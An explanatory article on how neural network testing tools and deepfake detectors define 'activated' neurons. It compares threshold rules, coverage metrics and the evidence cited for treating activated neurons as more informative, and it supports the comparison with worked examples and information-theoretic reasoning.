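# Activated and Inactivated Neurons as a Signal for Telling Neural Network Inputs Apart

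## Neurons, outputs and activation thresholds

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a voice recording, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple computing units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its output, for each input. Several methods for testing networks and for sorting their inputs record only whether a neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold. The neuron is *activated* on that input if it does and *inactivated* otherwise.

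The labels came into use through software testing. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a network by counting the neurons it activates, much as programmers count the lines of code that a test suite executes. Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues then used the labels to tell real faces from synthetic ones in photographs in *FakeSpotter* (2019), and real voices from synthetic ones in *DeepSonar* (2020). Their stated reason was that activated neurons could carry more information than inactivated ones and have more influence on later layers. Influence on later layers, information about the input and usefulness for telling inputs apart are different properties, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. All three also depend on the activation threshold, which researchers have set quite differently.

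### Neurons, layers and feature maps

A neuron computes its output in two steps. It multiplies each number that it receives from the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. It then passes the sum through an activation function. In the notation of Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, neuron *l* of layer *k* has a value *u* before the activation function and a value *v* after it:

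$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_{h} w_{k-1,h,l}\, v_{k-1,h}, \qquad v_{k,l} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{k,l}) = \max(0,\, u_{k,l})$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. Once training has fixed the weights and biases, only *u* and *v* vary from one input to the next.

Sun and colleagues give a small example in which two inputs feed three neurons with no biases. The weights from the first input are 4, 0 and −1, and those from the second are 1, −2 and 1. On the input (0, 1) the three sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the outputs after ReLU are 1, 0 and 1. On the input (0.1, 0.1) the sums are 0.5, −0.2 and exactly 0. Definitions differ on whether the third neuron is activated by this second input. Sun and colleagues count a ReLU neuron as activated whenever ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, which includes a sum of zero, but under a rule that requires an output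 greater than zero, the same neuron is inactivated. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a paper on testing the machine learning behind neurostimulation, restates the rule from *DeepXplore* with "greater than or equal to" in place of "greater than". This change hardly matters at most thresholds, but at a threshold of zero it makes the rule useless for ReLU, because ReLU outputs are never negative and every neuron would count as activated on every input.

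Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, also require a decision about what counts as one neuron. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called the kernel slides across the image and produces a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a grid called a feature map. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treats each position in the map as a separate neuron. *DeepTest* (2017), which is about testing the networks in self-driving cars, treats the whole map as the output of a single neuron, averages its values and compares the average with the threshold. In its illustration, a 3 × 3 kernel moves over a 5 × 5 image and produces a 3 × 3 map, which counts as nine neurons under the first method and one under the second.

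Pei and colleagues list 52 neurons for LeNet-1, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixel images. A single 5 × 5 kernel sliding over such an image produces values at 576 positions, so the total of 52 must count each whole feature map as one neuron and include the output units.

Whether a feature map counts as activated can depend on how its outputs are summarised. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a criterion that counts a map as activated when more than half of its positions have positive outputs. Suppose a small object in the corner of an image produces a map with one position at 9 and the other eight at zero. The average is 1, which exceeds a threshold of zero, so the map is activated if its outputs are averaged. It is inactivated under the majority criterion because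 only one of its nine positions is positive.

### Rules for the threshold

The simplest rule uses one threshold *t* for the entire network. Pei and colleagues call neuron *n* activated on input *x* if out(*n*, *x*) > *t*, where out(*n*, *x*) is the neuron's output. They set *t* to 0 in their main experiments, to 0.25 in one on the diversity of the tests they generated, and to 0.75 in a comparison with code coverage. Some networks produce numbers in one range in their intermediate layers and in another range at the end, so for these they first rescaled each layer:

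$$s(n,x) = \frac{\mathrm{out}(n,x) - \min_{m}\mathrm{out}(m,x)}{\max_{m}\mathrm{out}(m,x) - \min_{m}\mathrm{out}(m,x)}$$

The minimum and maximum run over the neurons *m* of the same layer on the same input. Unless all the outputs in the layer are equal, the largest becomes 1 and the smallest becomes 0, whatever their raw values. A threshold of 0.75 therefore activates at least one neuron in each such layer on every input and leaves at least one inactivated.

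Wang and colleagues, in *FakeSpotter*, objected that a single threshold for all layers is "too rough", since each layer has its own role in representing the input. Their replacement is a separate threshold for each layer, equal to the average output of all its neurons over all training inputs:

$$\xi_l = \frac{1}{|N_l|\,|T|}\sum_{n \in N_l}\ \sum_{x \in T} \mathrm{out}(n,x)$$

Here *N<sub>l</sub>* is the set of neurons in layer *l* and *T* the set of training inputs. The threshold stays fixed once the training inputs have gone through the network. For each new input, the detector counts how many neurons in each layer exceed the threshold and passes only those counts to the final classifier. *DeepSonar*, by Wang and colleagues, uses the same formula. The pseudocode in both papers differs from the formula, dividing by the number of layers in *FakeSpotter* and by only the number of inputs in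 *DeepSonar*. Taken literally, the *DeepSonar* pseudocode multiplies the formula's threshold by the number of neurons in the layer, so almost no neuron in a wide layer would exceed it. The printed formula is almost certainly the intended version.

Top-k selection treats the *k* neurons with the largest outputs in a layer as activated, instead of using a fixed threshold. In effect, the threshold sits just below the *k*-th largest output and changes with every input. Wang and colleagues' *DeepSonar* sets *k* to 5 in every monitored layer and passes the five output values to the classifier, without recording which neurons produced them.

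*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) records which *k* neurons have the highest outputs in each layer, but not the output values, and combines these neurons into one pattern for the whole network. These patterns divide inputs much more finely in some networks than in others. With *k* = 1, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits produced only 76 different patterns in LeNet-1, while 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 in VGG-19, an image classifier with 16,168 neurons. The VGG-19 patterns tell almost all the photographs apart, but their uniqueness doesn't show which photographs belong together.

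Ma and colleagues also proposed a finer description that compares each neuron with its own past. They record the lowest and highest output of neuron *n* over the training inputs, low<sub>n</sub> and high<sub>n</sub>, and divide the range between them into *k* equal sections. (This *k* has nothing to do with the one in top-k selection; in their experiments it is 1,000 or 10,000.) Below low<sub>n</sub> and above high<sub>n</sub> lie what they call corner-case regions, which no training input reaches. From this division they define several measures for a set of test inputs:

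- *k*-multisection neuron coverage is the share of all sections, over all neurons, that at least one test input reaches. It ignores outputs outside the training range.
- Neuron boundary coverage is the share of corner-case regions, two for each neuron, that at least one test input reaches.
- Strong neuron activation coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above high<sub>n</sub>.

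The bounds can be adjusted. Ma and colleagues found that the standard test images pushed 38.5% of LeNet-1's neurons above their upper bounds. That share fell to 23.1% when they raised each bound by half a standard deviation of the neuron's outputs, and to 17.3% when they raised it by a full standard deviation.

### One layer under different rules

The invented example below shows how far the rules can disagree. A layer has six ReLU neurons, A to F, with the listed outputs on one input. The layer's average output over the training inputs is 0.9, and top-k selection uses *k* = 2. The last column divides each neuron's training range into quarters.

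| Neuron | Output | Above 0? | Scaled output | Scaled output above 0.75? | Above layer mean? | In top 2? | Training range, and place in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | 0 | no | no | no | 0 to 1, lowest quarter |
| B | 0.2 | yes | 0.10 | no | no | no | 0 to 0.1, above the range |
| C | 0.6 | yes | 0.30 | no | no | no | 0 to 2, second quarter |
| D | 1.5 | yes | 0.75 | no | yes | no | 0 to 4, second quarter |
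| E | 1.7 | yes | 0.85 | yes | yes | yes | 0 to 2, top quarter |
| F | 2.0 | yes | 1.00 | yes | yes | yes | 0 to 10, lowest quarter |

Neuron D is activated under the zero and layer-mean thresholds and inactivated under the other two rules. (With "greater than or equal to", it would also pass the 0.75 test.) Neuron B's tiny output exceeds only the zero threshold, but it is twice B's highest value in training. Neuron F's output of 2.0 is the largest in the layer and passes every test, although it is low for a neuron that can reach 10. "Activated" can mean that an output is large compared with zero, the rest of the layer, the layer's average in training, or the neuron's own usual output, and an output that is large in one of these senses need not be large in another.

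Scaling makes a neuron's label depend on the other neurons in its layer. If F's output rises from 2.0 to 4.0 and the other outputs stay the same, E's scaled output drops from 0.85 to 0.425 and E becomes inactivated, even though its own output has not changed. Top-k selection also depends on the other neurons, because a neuron leaves the top *k* only when another overtakes it, which does not happen to E in this example.

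The rules also discard different information. Halving all six outputs, as a fainter version of the same image might, leaves the labels unchanged at threshold zero, after scaling and under top-k selection, so none of these rules reflects the overall strength of the layer. The layer-mean threshold does reflect it, since the number of activated neurons falls from three to one. Its weakness is that it applies the same threshold to neurons whose outputs are usually strong and neurons whose outputs are usually weak. Neuron B never exceeded 0.1 in training, so a threshold of 0.9 labels it inactivated on every training input, and its label cannot help tell those inputs apart.

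Counting the activated neurons loses even more information, because the count doesn't record which neurons they are. If a second input swapped the outputs of A and E, so that A gave 1.7 and E gave 0, the layer-mean count would still be three and the two largest values would still be 2.0 and 1.7. The features that *FakeSpotter* and *DeepSonar* extract from this layer would therefore be identical for the two inputs. The on/off pattern, which lists the activated neurons, would differ. The comparison with training ranges would also differ, because A would be far above any output it gave in training.

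Some later measures in software testing use neurons' continuous outputs instead of binary labels. Guo and colleagues describe several, including one that computes how much each neuron's output varies over a test set and how the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together.

### Neuron coverage

A label belongs to one neuron on one input. Neuron coverage belongs to a set of inputs: it is the share of a network's neurons that at least one input in the set activates. With *N* for the set of all neurons and *T* for the set of test inputs,

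$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \exists\, x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\,\}|}{|N|}$$

The formula that Pei and colleagues printed has ∀ ("for all") where this one has ∃ ("there exists"). Read literally, theirs would count a neuron only if every test input activated it. This is almost certainly a slip, because elsewhere they describe an output above the threshold "for at least one input", and their test generator keeps a list of the neurons activated so far and searches for inputs that will activate one of the rest. Under "for all", a new input could lower coverage but never raise it, yet the coverage they measured for LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0.75 rises from 32.7% with ten random test images to 57.7% with the full set of 10,000. Their worked example, in which a picture of a red car activates five neurons out of eight and gives a coverage of 0.625, fits both readings because it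 has only one input.

Later papers, including *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) and *Identifying phase transitions in physical systems with neural networks* (2024), count a neuron as covered if "at least one" input activates it. In the six-neuron layer, at a threshold of zero, the original input activates B to F, and the input with A and E swapped activates every neuron except E. Together they cover all six neurons. Under "for all", which requires every input to activate the neuron, they would cover only B, C, D and F.

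A coverage figure means little without its threshold. Usman and colleagues ran the standard test images through several networks at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. As the threshold rose, coverage of LeNet-1 fell from 100% to 61.9%, 31.0% and then 23.8%. Coverage of ResNet20, a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs, was still 99.2% at 0.5 but fell to 14.0% at 0.75.

Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. The LeNet-1 percentages in Usman and colleagues are consistent with a total of 42 neurons, with 26, 13 and 10 activated at the three higher thresholds, but *DeepXplore* lists 52. Their figures for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 also imply ten fewer neurons than *DeepXplore* lists, and a digit classifier's output layer has ten neurons. Ma and colleagues report that the standard digit test set reaches 38.5% strong neuron activation coverage on LeNet-1, while Usman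 and colleagues report 0.87%. Part of this gap may arise because the networks were trained separately, but differences in implementation are also a likely cause.

*FakeSpotter*, by Wang and colleagues, uses the potentially confusing term "mean neuron coverage" for the number of activated neurons in one layer on one input. The measure is not a share of neurons and does not describe a test set.

### What a threshold of zero means

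A ReLU neuron with an output of zero adds nothing to any sum in the next layer, and it stays at zero under small changes to the input as long as its own sum remains negative. A threshold of 0.75 marks no comparable change, since neurons with outputs just below and just above it behave almost identically.

Labels at a threshold of zero also stay the same when a neuron is rescaled, while most of the other labels can change. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 20 and dividing its outgoing weights by 20 makes its output 20 times as large but leaves the function the network computes unchanged. For neuron B, this raises the output from 0.2 to 4.0, the highest in the layer. B is then in the top two and above the layer mean, and the scaled outputs of the other neurons fall. B's label at zero doesn't change, and neither does its position relative to its own training range, which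 grows by the same factor.

For other activation functions, an output of zero has a different meaning or none. The sigmoid function maps every sum to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so at a threshold of zero every sigmoid neuron is activated on every input, and a single test image yields full coverage. A sum of zero gives an output of 0.5.

Tanh outputs range from −1 to 1, so a threshold of zero separates positive outputs from negative ones. A tanh neuron at −0.9 therefore counts as inactivated, even though it changes the sums in the next layer as much as one at +0.9, in the opposite direction. Scaling within the layer then shifts the boundary between positive and negative outputs. If the outputs run from −0.9 to 0.9, a neuron that outputs zero, and so contributes nothing to the next layer, has a scaled value of 0.5. In a ReLU layer with at least one neuron at zero, an output of zero is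 still zero after scaling.

GELU, an activation function common in language models, resembles ReLU. It multiplies a neuron's weighted sum by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that sum, so large positive sums pass almost unchanged and large negative ones come out close to zero. Smaller negative sums give small negative outputs, the lowest being about −0.17 for a sum near −0.75. A threshold of zero still separates positive sums from negative ones, but unlike with ReLU, inactivated neurons can still affect the next layer. For example, a neuron with a sum of 0.01 outputs about 0.005 and counts as activated, while a neuron that outputs −0.17 counts as inactivated but, given equal outgoing weights, contributes more than thirty times as much in magnitude to the next layer.

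## The claim about activated neurons and the papers cited for it

Wang and colleagues write in *DeepSonar* that activated neurons "could carry more information" than inactivated ones and have a large influence on the layers that follow. They conclude that activated neurons are the ones to monitor when telling inputs apart. They attribute the claim to "recent studies" and cite four papers on testing neural networks: *DeepXplore*, *DeepGauge*, *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and *DeepCT* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019).

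The cited papers support the part of the claim about influence, but only by argument, without measurements. *DeepXplore*, *DeepGauge* and *DeepMutation* do not test the part about information, and *DeepCT* addresses a different question, according to two of the others. Lei Ma is the first author of three of the four papers and a co-author of *DeepSonar*, so *DeepXplore* is the only independent source.

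A second statement in *DeepSonar* concerns top-k selection. Wang and colleagues "conjecture", without citing anything, that the neurons with the largest outputs are critical and strongly influence how the network represents an input. The two statements are very similar, but the paper presents the first as a finding of earlier research and the second as a guess.

*FakeSpotter*, the earlier of the two detectors, similarly states that "studies have shown" that activated neurons are good at capturing subtle features of inputs. The sentence has no citation and doesn't mention later layers or inactivated neurons. The paper then cites four works for the use of "critical activated neurons" in detecting adversarial examples, but one of them, *DeepMutation*, measures the quality of test sets and doesn't detect adversarial examples. The abstract is more careful, saying that earlier work established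 neuron coverage as a criterion for testing networks and calling the extension to detecting fake faces a conjecture.

### Influence on later layers

The argument about influence comes from *DeepXplore*, where Pei and colleagues explain why ordinary test sets miss errors, starting with conventional software. If a faulty line sits in a branch that runs only when an input equals one particular value, the fault stays hidden until a test supplies that value. Programmers therefore check which lines their tests have executed. A neural network has no such branches, since every neuron computes an output on every input, so the comparison needs something in the network that corresponds to an executed line.

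Pei and colleagues argue that a neuron has less influence on the neurons downstream as its output gets lower, and none when its output is zero. On this view, an activated neuron corresponds to an executed line of code. They illustrate the idea with a drawing of a small network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. Each neuron is labeled with the property it detects, such as "Nose" or "Red", and its output represents its confidence. A picture of a clown with a red nose would produce high outputs in both of these neurons, a combination that randomly chosen test pictures would rarely produce. They acknowledge in a footnote that real neurons do not always correspond to particular objects or properties.

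This passage is a premise of the coverage measure, and no experiment in the paper tests it. Pei and colleagues do not change a neuron's output and record the effect on later layers. The passage also compares only high and low outputs of the same neuron, which is narrower than the comparison in *DeepSonar*. A detector that monitors activated neurons needs a comparison between different neurons on the same input.

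Ma and colleagues make a related point in a footnote to *DeepGauge*. They note that ReLU sets negative values to zero, which stops the neuron from influencing the following layers. They offer this as a possible reason why test inputs push neurons above their training range more often than below it. The point about influence follows from the definition of ReLU and supports only a threshold of zero.

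*DeepMutation* comes closest to having the tools for a proper test. Mutation testing, in ordinary software, is a way of grading a set of tests: programmers introduce small faults on purpose, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and count how many of the faults the tests reveal. Ma and colleagues apply this to neural networks. Eight of their operators alter a trained network directly, and two of the eight act on the properties that the claim is about:

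- Neuron effect blocking sets all the weights from a neuron to the next layer to zero, so that the neuron no longer affects the result on any input.
- Neuron activation inverse changes the sign of a neuron's value just before the activation function. A ReLU neuron with a sum of 2 then outputs 0 instead of 2, and one with a sum of −2 outputs 2 instead of 0.

To test the claim about influence directly, an experimenter could take one input, block some of the neurons activated on it, then block an equal number of inactivated ones, and compare the changes in the network's output. With ReLU, the comparison would be informative at any threshold above zero, but not at zero, where the inactivated neurons already output zero and blocking them changes nothing.

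Ma and colleagues did not run it, since they had a different purpose. They picked 1% of the neurons at random, whatever their outputs, and generated 50 altered networks for each operator that works on weights or neurons. Across three image classifiers and several test sets, the altered networks misclassified on average between 1.5% and 11.5% of the inputs that the original network had classified correctly. These averages pool the results of all the operators, so there is no separate figure for blocking or for inversion. Ma and colleagues also discarded altered networks with error rates above 20%. That rule is sensible for grading tests, but it would remove the cases in which the chosen neurons mattered most.

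The experiment did show that test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes revealed more of the faults than test sets drawn mostly from one class. The paper explains neurons' differing effects on the final decision by the strength of their connections. These strengths are fixed once training ends, so they do not distinguish inputs that activate a neuron from inputs that do not.

### Activated neurons shared within and across classes

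The most relevant experiment in the cited papers is a short one in *DeepXplore*. Pei and colleagues tested whether two images of the same digit activate more of the same neurons than two images of different digits do. They used LeNet-5, a small digit classifier in which they count 268 neurons, and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They drew 100 pairs of images with the same label, such as two 8s, and 100 pairs with different labels, such as an 8 and a 4, and counted the neurons that both images in each pair activated.

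Each image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 activated neurons in common, and two images of different digits had 45.9. The first two rows below are the published averages, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Average number of neurons, out of 268 | Same digit | Different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Activated by each image | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Activated by both images | 74.2 | 45.9 |
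| Activated by both, expected by chance | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| Activated by at least one image | 94.0 | 121.3 |
| Activated by neither image | 174.0 | 146.7 |
| Activated by exactly one image | 19.8 | 75.4 |

The figure for chance assumes that each image activates a random selection of neurons. If the second image activates 84 of the 268, or 31%, it should activate about 31% of the first image's 84, which is 26. Both observed overlaps are far above that. As a share of all the neurons that at least one image of the pair activates, the overlap is 74.2 / 94.0, or about 0.79, for the same digit and 45.9 / 121.3, or about 0.38, for different digits. (These are ratios of averages, which can differ slightly from the average of the ratios for individual pairs.)

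The overlap between different digits is 45.9, about 1.8 times the chance level, which suggests that some neurons are activated on most images whatever the digit. The ten output units are likely examples. Their values are probabilities, which are greater than zero for every image, so at a threshold of zero all ten would always count as activated. These neurons raise the overlap for every pair but don't help tell the digits apart. The evidence that activation depends on the digit is the gap between 45.9 and 74.2.

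That large gap supports the conclusion that, in this network, the on/off pattern is related to the class of the input. It is not evidence that activated neurons are more informative than inactivated ones. Pei and colleagues did not compare the two, and comparing the whole lists could not favour either, because with on/off labels every neuron missing from the activated list is inactivated. Accordingly, two images of the same digit share on average about 27 more inactivated neurons and about 28 more activated neurons than two images of different digits do.

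Pei and colleagues report no standard deviation or other measure of spread, so readers cannot tell how often two images of different digits overlap more than two images of the same digit. A detector's accuracy depends on this, because it has to classify individual inputs. They ran the experiment on only one of their paper's fifteen networks, a small one. The largest, ResNet50, has 94,059 neurons by their count. They also do not give the threshold for this experiment, although their default is zero.

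There is no comparison with the raw images either. Two handwritten 8s usually have more inked pixels in common than an 8 and a 4, so part of the overlap between neurons may just reflect similarity already in the images. Counting the pixel overlap as well would have shown how much the network adds.

Pei and colleagues take the result to confirm a broader claim, that neuron coverage can estimate how many rules a test set exercises. They reason that different classes match different rules the network has learned. They also rely on the premise that each neuron tends to extract a specific feature independently of the others, and they cite earlier work for it. The experiment counts neurons and does not identify any rules.

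The connection to fake faces and voices is even weaker. A real voice and a good imitation presumably differ more subtly than an 8 and a 4 do. The overlap also depends on which neurons are activated, and the detectors do not record that.

### The most active neurons and adversarial examples

In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues pay special attention to highly active neurons because, according to interpretability research, these neurons "might potentially deliver useful learning patterns". They call this an intuition and cite two 2018 papers for it, one by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues on concept activation vectors and one by Zhou, Sun and colleagues on removing individual units from image classifiers. A reader who follows the citation in *DeepSonar* to *DeepGauge* therefore finds a tentative statement and two further references. The coverage measures that Ma and colleagues build on this intuition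 cannot confirm it, because they are definitions.

Their experiments do bear on whether neuron outputs can tell inputs apart. They generated adversarial versions of the test images with several standard attacks, added each adversarial set to the original images, and measured coverage again. On LeNet-4, another small digit classifier, the original images pushed 13.5% of neurons above their highest output in training. Adding the images from one attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), raised the share to 27.7%.

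Some rise is expected because the combined set is twice as large and adding images can never lower coverage. Ma and colleagues do not report what happens when they add the same number of fresh, ordinary images. But size alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because the results differ so much between attacks. Adding images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes that still cause an error, also doubled the set for LeNet-4 but left the share at 13.5%.

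The same results can be used to compare high and low outputs, which the paper does not do. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs beyond either end of the training range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those beyond the upper end. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives the share of neurons that at least one image pushed below the lower end of their training range. In the table, FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) is an attack that changes an image in one step, and BIM (the basic iterative method) is an attack that takes many smaller steps.

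| Network and attack | Neurons pushed above training range | Neurons pushed below training range |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, JSMA | 13.5% → 27.7% | 4.7% → 4.7% |
| VGG-19, FGSM | 4.6% → 10.5% | 1.0% → 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, BIM | 4.7% → 13.1% | 3.5% → 9.9% |

On the digit classifier, only unusually high outputs became more common. On the two large photograph classifiers, unusually low outputs increased by 5.9 and 6.4 percentage points, and unusually high ones by 5.9 and 8.4. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general rule that the useful signal is in high outputs, although an output below a neuron's training range is not the same as an inactivated neuron. Ma and colleagues planned to study measures that combine "hyperactive and hypoactive neurons".

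They also tested plain neuron coverage, the measure from *DeepXplore*, on the same images. At thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, coverage was almost the same with and without the adversarial images, for both digits and photographs. They concluded that the measure could not differentiate ordinary images from adversarial ones. They attributed this to using a single threshold, which works poorly for neurons with very different usual outputs, and to rescaling each layer separately for every input, which removes differences in strength between inputs.

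This result is the closest in the cited papers to a test of whether fixed on/off labels reveal a subtle change in the input, and it is negative. It does not rule out the detectors' approach. Coverage pools a whole set of images, so once an ordinary image has activated a neuron, an adversarial image that activates it again adds no coverage, even if the two images have different on/off patterns. The detectors instead look at one input at a time, and they use a separate threshold for each layer. *DeepSonar* justifies its per-layer thresholds by the weakness of a single global threshold, for which it cites *DeepGauge*.

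### Combinations of neuron states

*DeepCT* is based on combinatorial testing, in which engineers test combinations of settings as well as each setting separately. According to Ma and colleagues in *DeepGauge*, *DeepCT* defines coverage by the interactions between neurons in a layer and aims to find a reasonable number of defects with relatively few tests. *DeepMutation* describes it in much the same way. Neither description mentions comparing activated and inactivated neurons or measuring their influence.

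A simple version of the idea uses pairs of on/off labels. Two neurons can be both on, both off, or one on and the other off in either order, which makes four combinations. The six-neuron layer from the earlier example has 15 pairs and so 60 combinations. At a threshold of zero, the original input and the one with A and E swapped reach full neuron coverage between them, but they produce only 24 of the 60 combinations. No input so far has switched off B, C, D or F, for instance, so every combination that requires one of these to be off is still untested.

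This scheme gives inactivated neurons as much weight as activated ones. Three of the four combinations for each pair include at least one inactivated neuron, so a test set that activated every neuron on every input would cover only 15 of the 60 combinations. Such a measure is based on the idea that a neuron's state matters in combination with its neighbours' states, whether they are on or off, which gives no reason to monitor only the activated neurons.

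## What theory says about influence and information

Pei and colleagues assume that a neuron's influence shrinks as its output shrinks and vanishes when the output is zero. This is true of a single neuron with fixed outgoing weights. But we can't tell which of two neurons has more influence from their outputs alone, because the network multiplies each output by a weight before adding it to the next layer's inputs.

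### Outputs and outgoing weights

The contribution of neuron *h* to neuron *l* in the next layer is one term of the next neuron's weighted sum, the product of *h*'s output and the weight of the connection:

$$c_{h \to l} = w_{h,l}\, v_h$$

Suppose three ReLU neurons P, Q and R feed a neuron with a bias of 2. Their outputs are 2.0, 0.5 and 0, and their weights are 0.1, −3 and 5, so the next neuron's sum is 2 + 0.2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.7.

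| Neuron | Output | Activated at 0.75? | Outgoing weight | Contribution | Next sum without this neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | no | −3 | −1.5 | 2.2 |
| R | 0 | no | 5 | 0 | 0.7 |

Q is inactivated at a threshold of 0.75, but its contribution is 7.5 times as large as P's in magnitude. Removing Q more than triples the next neuron's sum, while removing P lowers it by 0.2. If the bias were 0 instead of 2, the sum would be −1.3 and the next neuron would output zero. Removing P would then leave the output at zero because the sum would stay negative, but removing Q would make the sum positive and switch the next neuron on.

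Contributions also stay the same when a neuron's incoming weights and bias are scaled up and its outgoing weights are scaled down to match, whereas most activation labels change.

A weaker version of the claim, that neurons with larger outputs make larger contributions on average, may well be true. It holds if the sizes of outputs and outgoing weights are unrelated across a layer. But training can make them related, and only measurements on trained networks can show whether it does. A neuron also makes a separate contribution through each outgoing connection, so it can barely affect one neuron in the next layer and dominate the sum of another.

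### Contribution coverage

For this reason, Zhou, Dou and colleagues object to the usual labels in *DeepCon* and replace a neuron's output with its contribution, which is the output multiplied by the connection weight. In their example, three neurons with outputs of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 feed an output neuron through weights of 0.5, 1.3 and 1. At an output threshold of 0.25, only the second neuron is inactivated, yet it contributes 0.26 to the result, more than the 0.2 from the first.

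For each receiving neuron, their method discards contributions of exactly zero and rescales the rest so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. A contribution is activated if its rescaled value exceeds the threshold and the receiving neuron is activated. The method therefore starts from the output neuron of the predicted class and works back through the layers. In the illustration, the three contributions become 0, 0.6 and 1, so at a threshold of 0.25 the first neuron is excluded and the second is kept.

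This rule takes account of weights but measures influence poorly when contributions are negative. Applied to P, Q and R, it discards R and gives P a value of 1 and Q a value of 0, so Q counts as inactivated at every threshold even though it has the largest effect of the three. The rule finds the neurons that increase the next sum most, whereas a rule based on absolute values would have chosen Q. Zhou and colleagues note that, after ReLU, connections with negative weights will hardly ever pass a high threshold.

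They also tested whether contributions help to detect adversarial examples. For each digit, they collected the connections activated by correctly classified training images, and they flagged a test image if too few of its activated connections were in the collection for its class. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with an equal number of neurons chosen by output. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Choosing by contribution gave 0.88 on LeNet-4 and 0.92 on LeNet-5, while choosing by output gave 0.82 and 0.72. The comparison suggests that taking the weights into account helps a detector, but it covers only one attack on two small networks. It also measures only detection, so it doesn't show that the chosen contributions have more influence on the network's result.

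### Neurons that are off but could switch on

R adds nothing to the next sum, but its weight of 5 is the largest of the three. If a change in the input raised R's output to 0.5, the next sum would rise from 0.7 to 3.2. How easily R could switch on depends on its sum before ReLU. A slight change to the input could be enough if that sum is −0.01, but it would take a large change if the sum is −10. R's output is zero in both cases, so a method that uses only outputs cannot distinguish them.

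The statement that a zero output has no influence also takes zero as the point of comparison. Suppose that R's average output over the training inputs is 0.4, so that it usually adds 2.0 to the next sum. On an input that leaves R at zero, the sum is 2.0 lower than it would be with R at its usual level. With *m<sub>h</sub>* for each neuron's average output, and *u<sub>l</sub>* and *b<sub>l</sub>* for the next neuron's sum and bias, the sum divides into two parts:

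$$u_l = \Big(b_l + \sum_h w_{h,l}\, m_h\Big) + \sum_h w_{h,l}\,(v_h - m_h)$$

The part in large brackets is the same for every input. Inputs differ only in the second part, where a neuron matters more the further its output is from its average, in either direction. If P outputs 2.0 on every input, it is always activated and always contributes 0.2, but we could add this 0.2 to the bias and delete P without changing the sum on any input. An experimenter who removes neurons must also choose between zero and the average as the point of comparison. Setting an inactivated ReLU neuron to zero has no effect because its output is already zero, but setting it to its average can have a large effect.

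### Information in a single state

Information theory measures how far an observation narrows down the possibilities. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, set out the three quantities needed here. The surprisal of a state *s* depends only on its probability, entropy is the average surprisal over all states, and mutual information is the reduction in entropy from knowing something else:

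$$h(s) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p(s)}, \qquad H(S) = \sum_s p(s)\,h(s), \qquad I(S;X) = H(S) - H(S\,|\,X)$$

If *S* is a neuron's on/off state and *X* is the input, H(*S* | *X*) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once the input is known. A trained network with fixed weights always gives the same state for the same input, so H(*S* | *X*) is zero and the mutual information between *S* and *X* equals the entropy of *S*.

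If a neuron is activated on 100 of 1,000 equally likely inputs, learning that it is activated narrows the possibilities from 1,000 to 100, which gives log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32 bits, of information. Learning that it is inactivated leaves 900 possibilities and gives only 0.15 bits. The average information from learning the neuron's state is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47 bits.

| Share of inputs that activate the neuron | Bits when on | Bits when off | Average bits |
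|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0 | (never off) | 0 |

The rows for 10% and 90% are the same with on and off swapped, so the rarer state is more informative, whether it is on or off. The average information is highest for a neuron that is on half the time, when both states are equally informative.

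If a neuron is on for every input or off for every input, its state carries no information about the input. Such neurons are apparently common. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Kumar and colleagues in which a large proportion of the ReLU neurons in a trained network were either on for all training examples or off for all of them. A neuron that is always on can still strongly influence the next layer, even though its state carries no information.

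Activated neurons are often in the minority, and this rarity gives the original claim some support. In the overlap experiment on LeNet-5, each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons, or 31%. A neuron that was on for 31% of images would give 1.67 bits of information when on and 0.54 when off. Top-*k* selection makes activation rare by design. If *k* is 5 in a layer of 500 neurons, each neuron is selected for 1% of inputs on average. But that information is in which neurons are selected, and *DeepSonar* doesn't record that.

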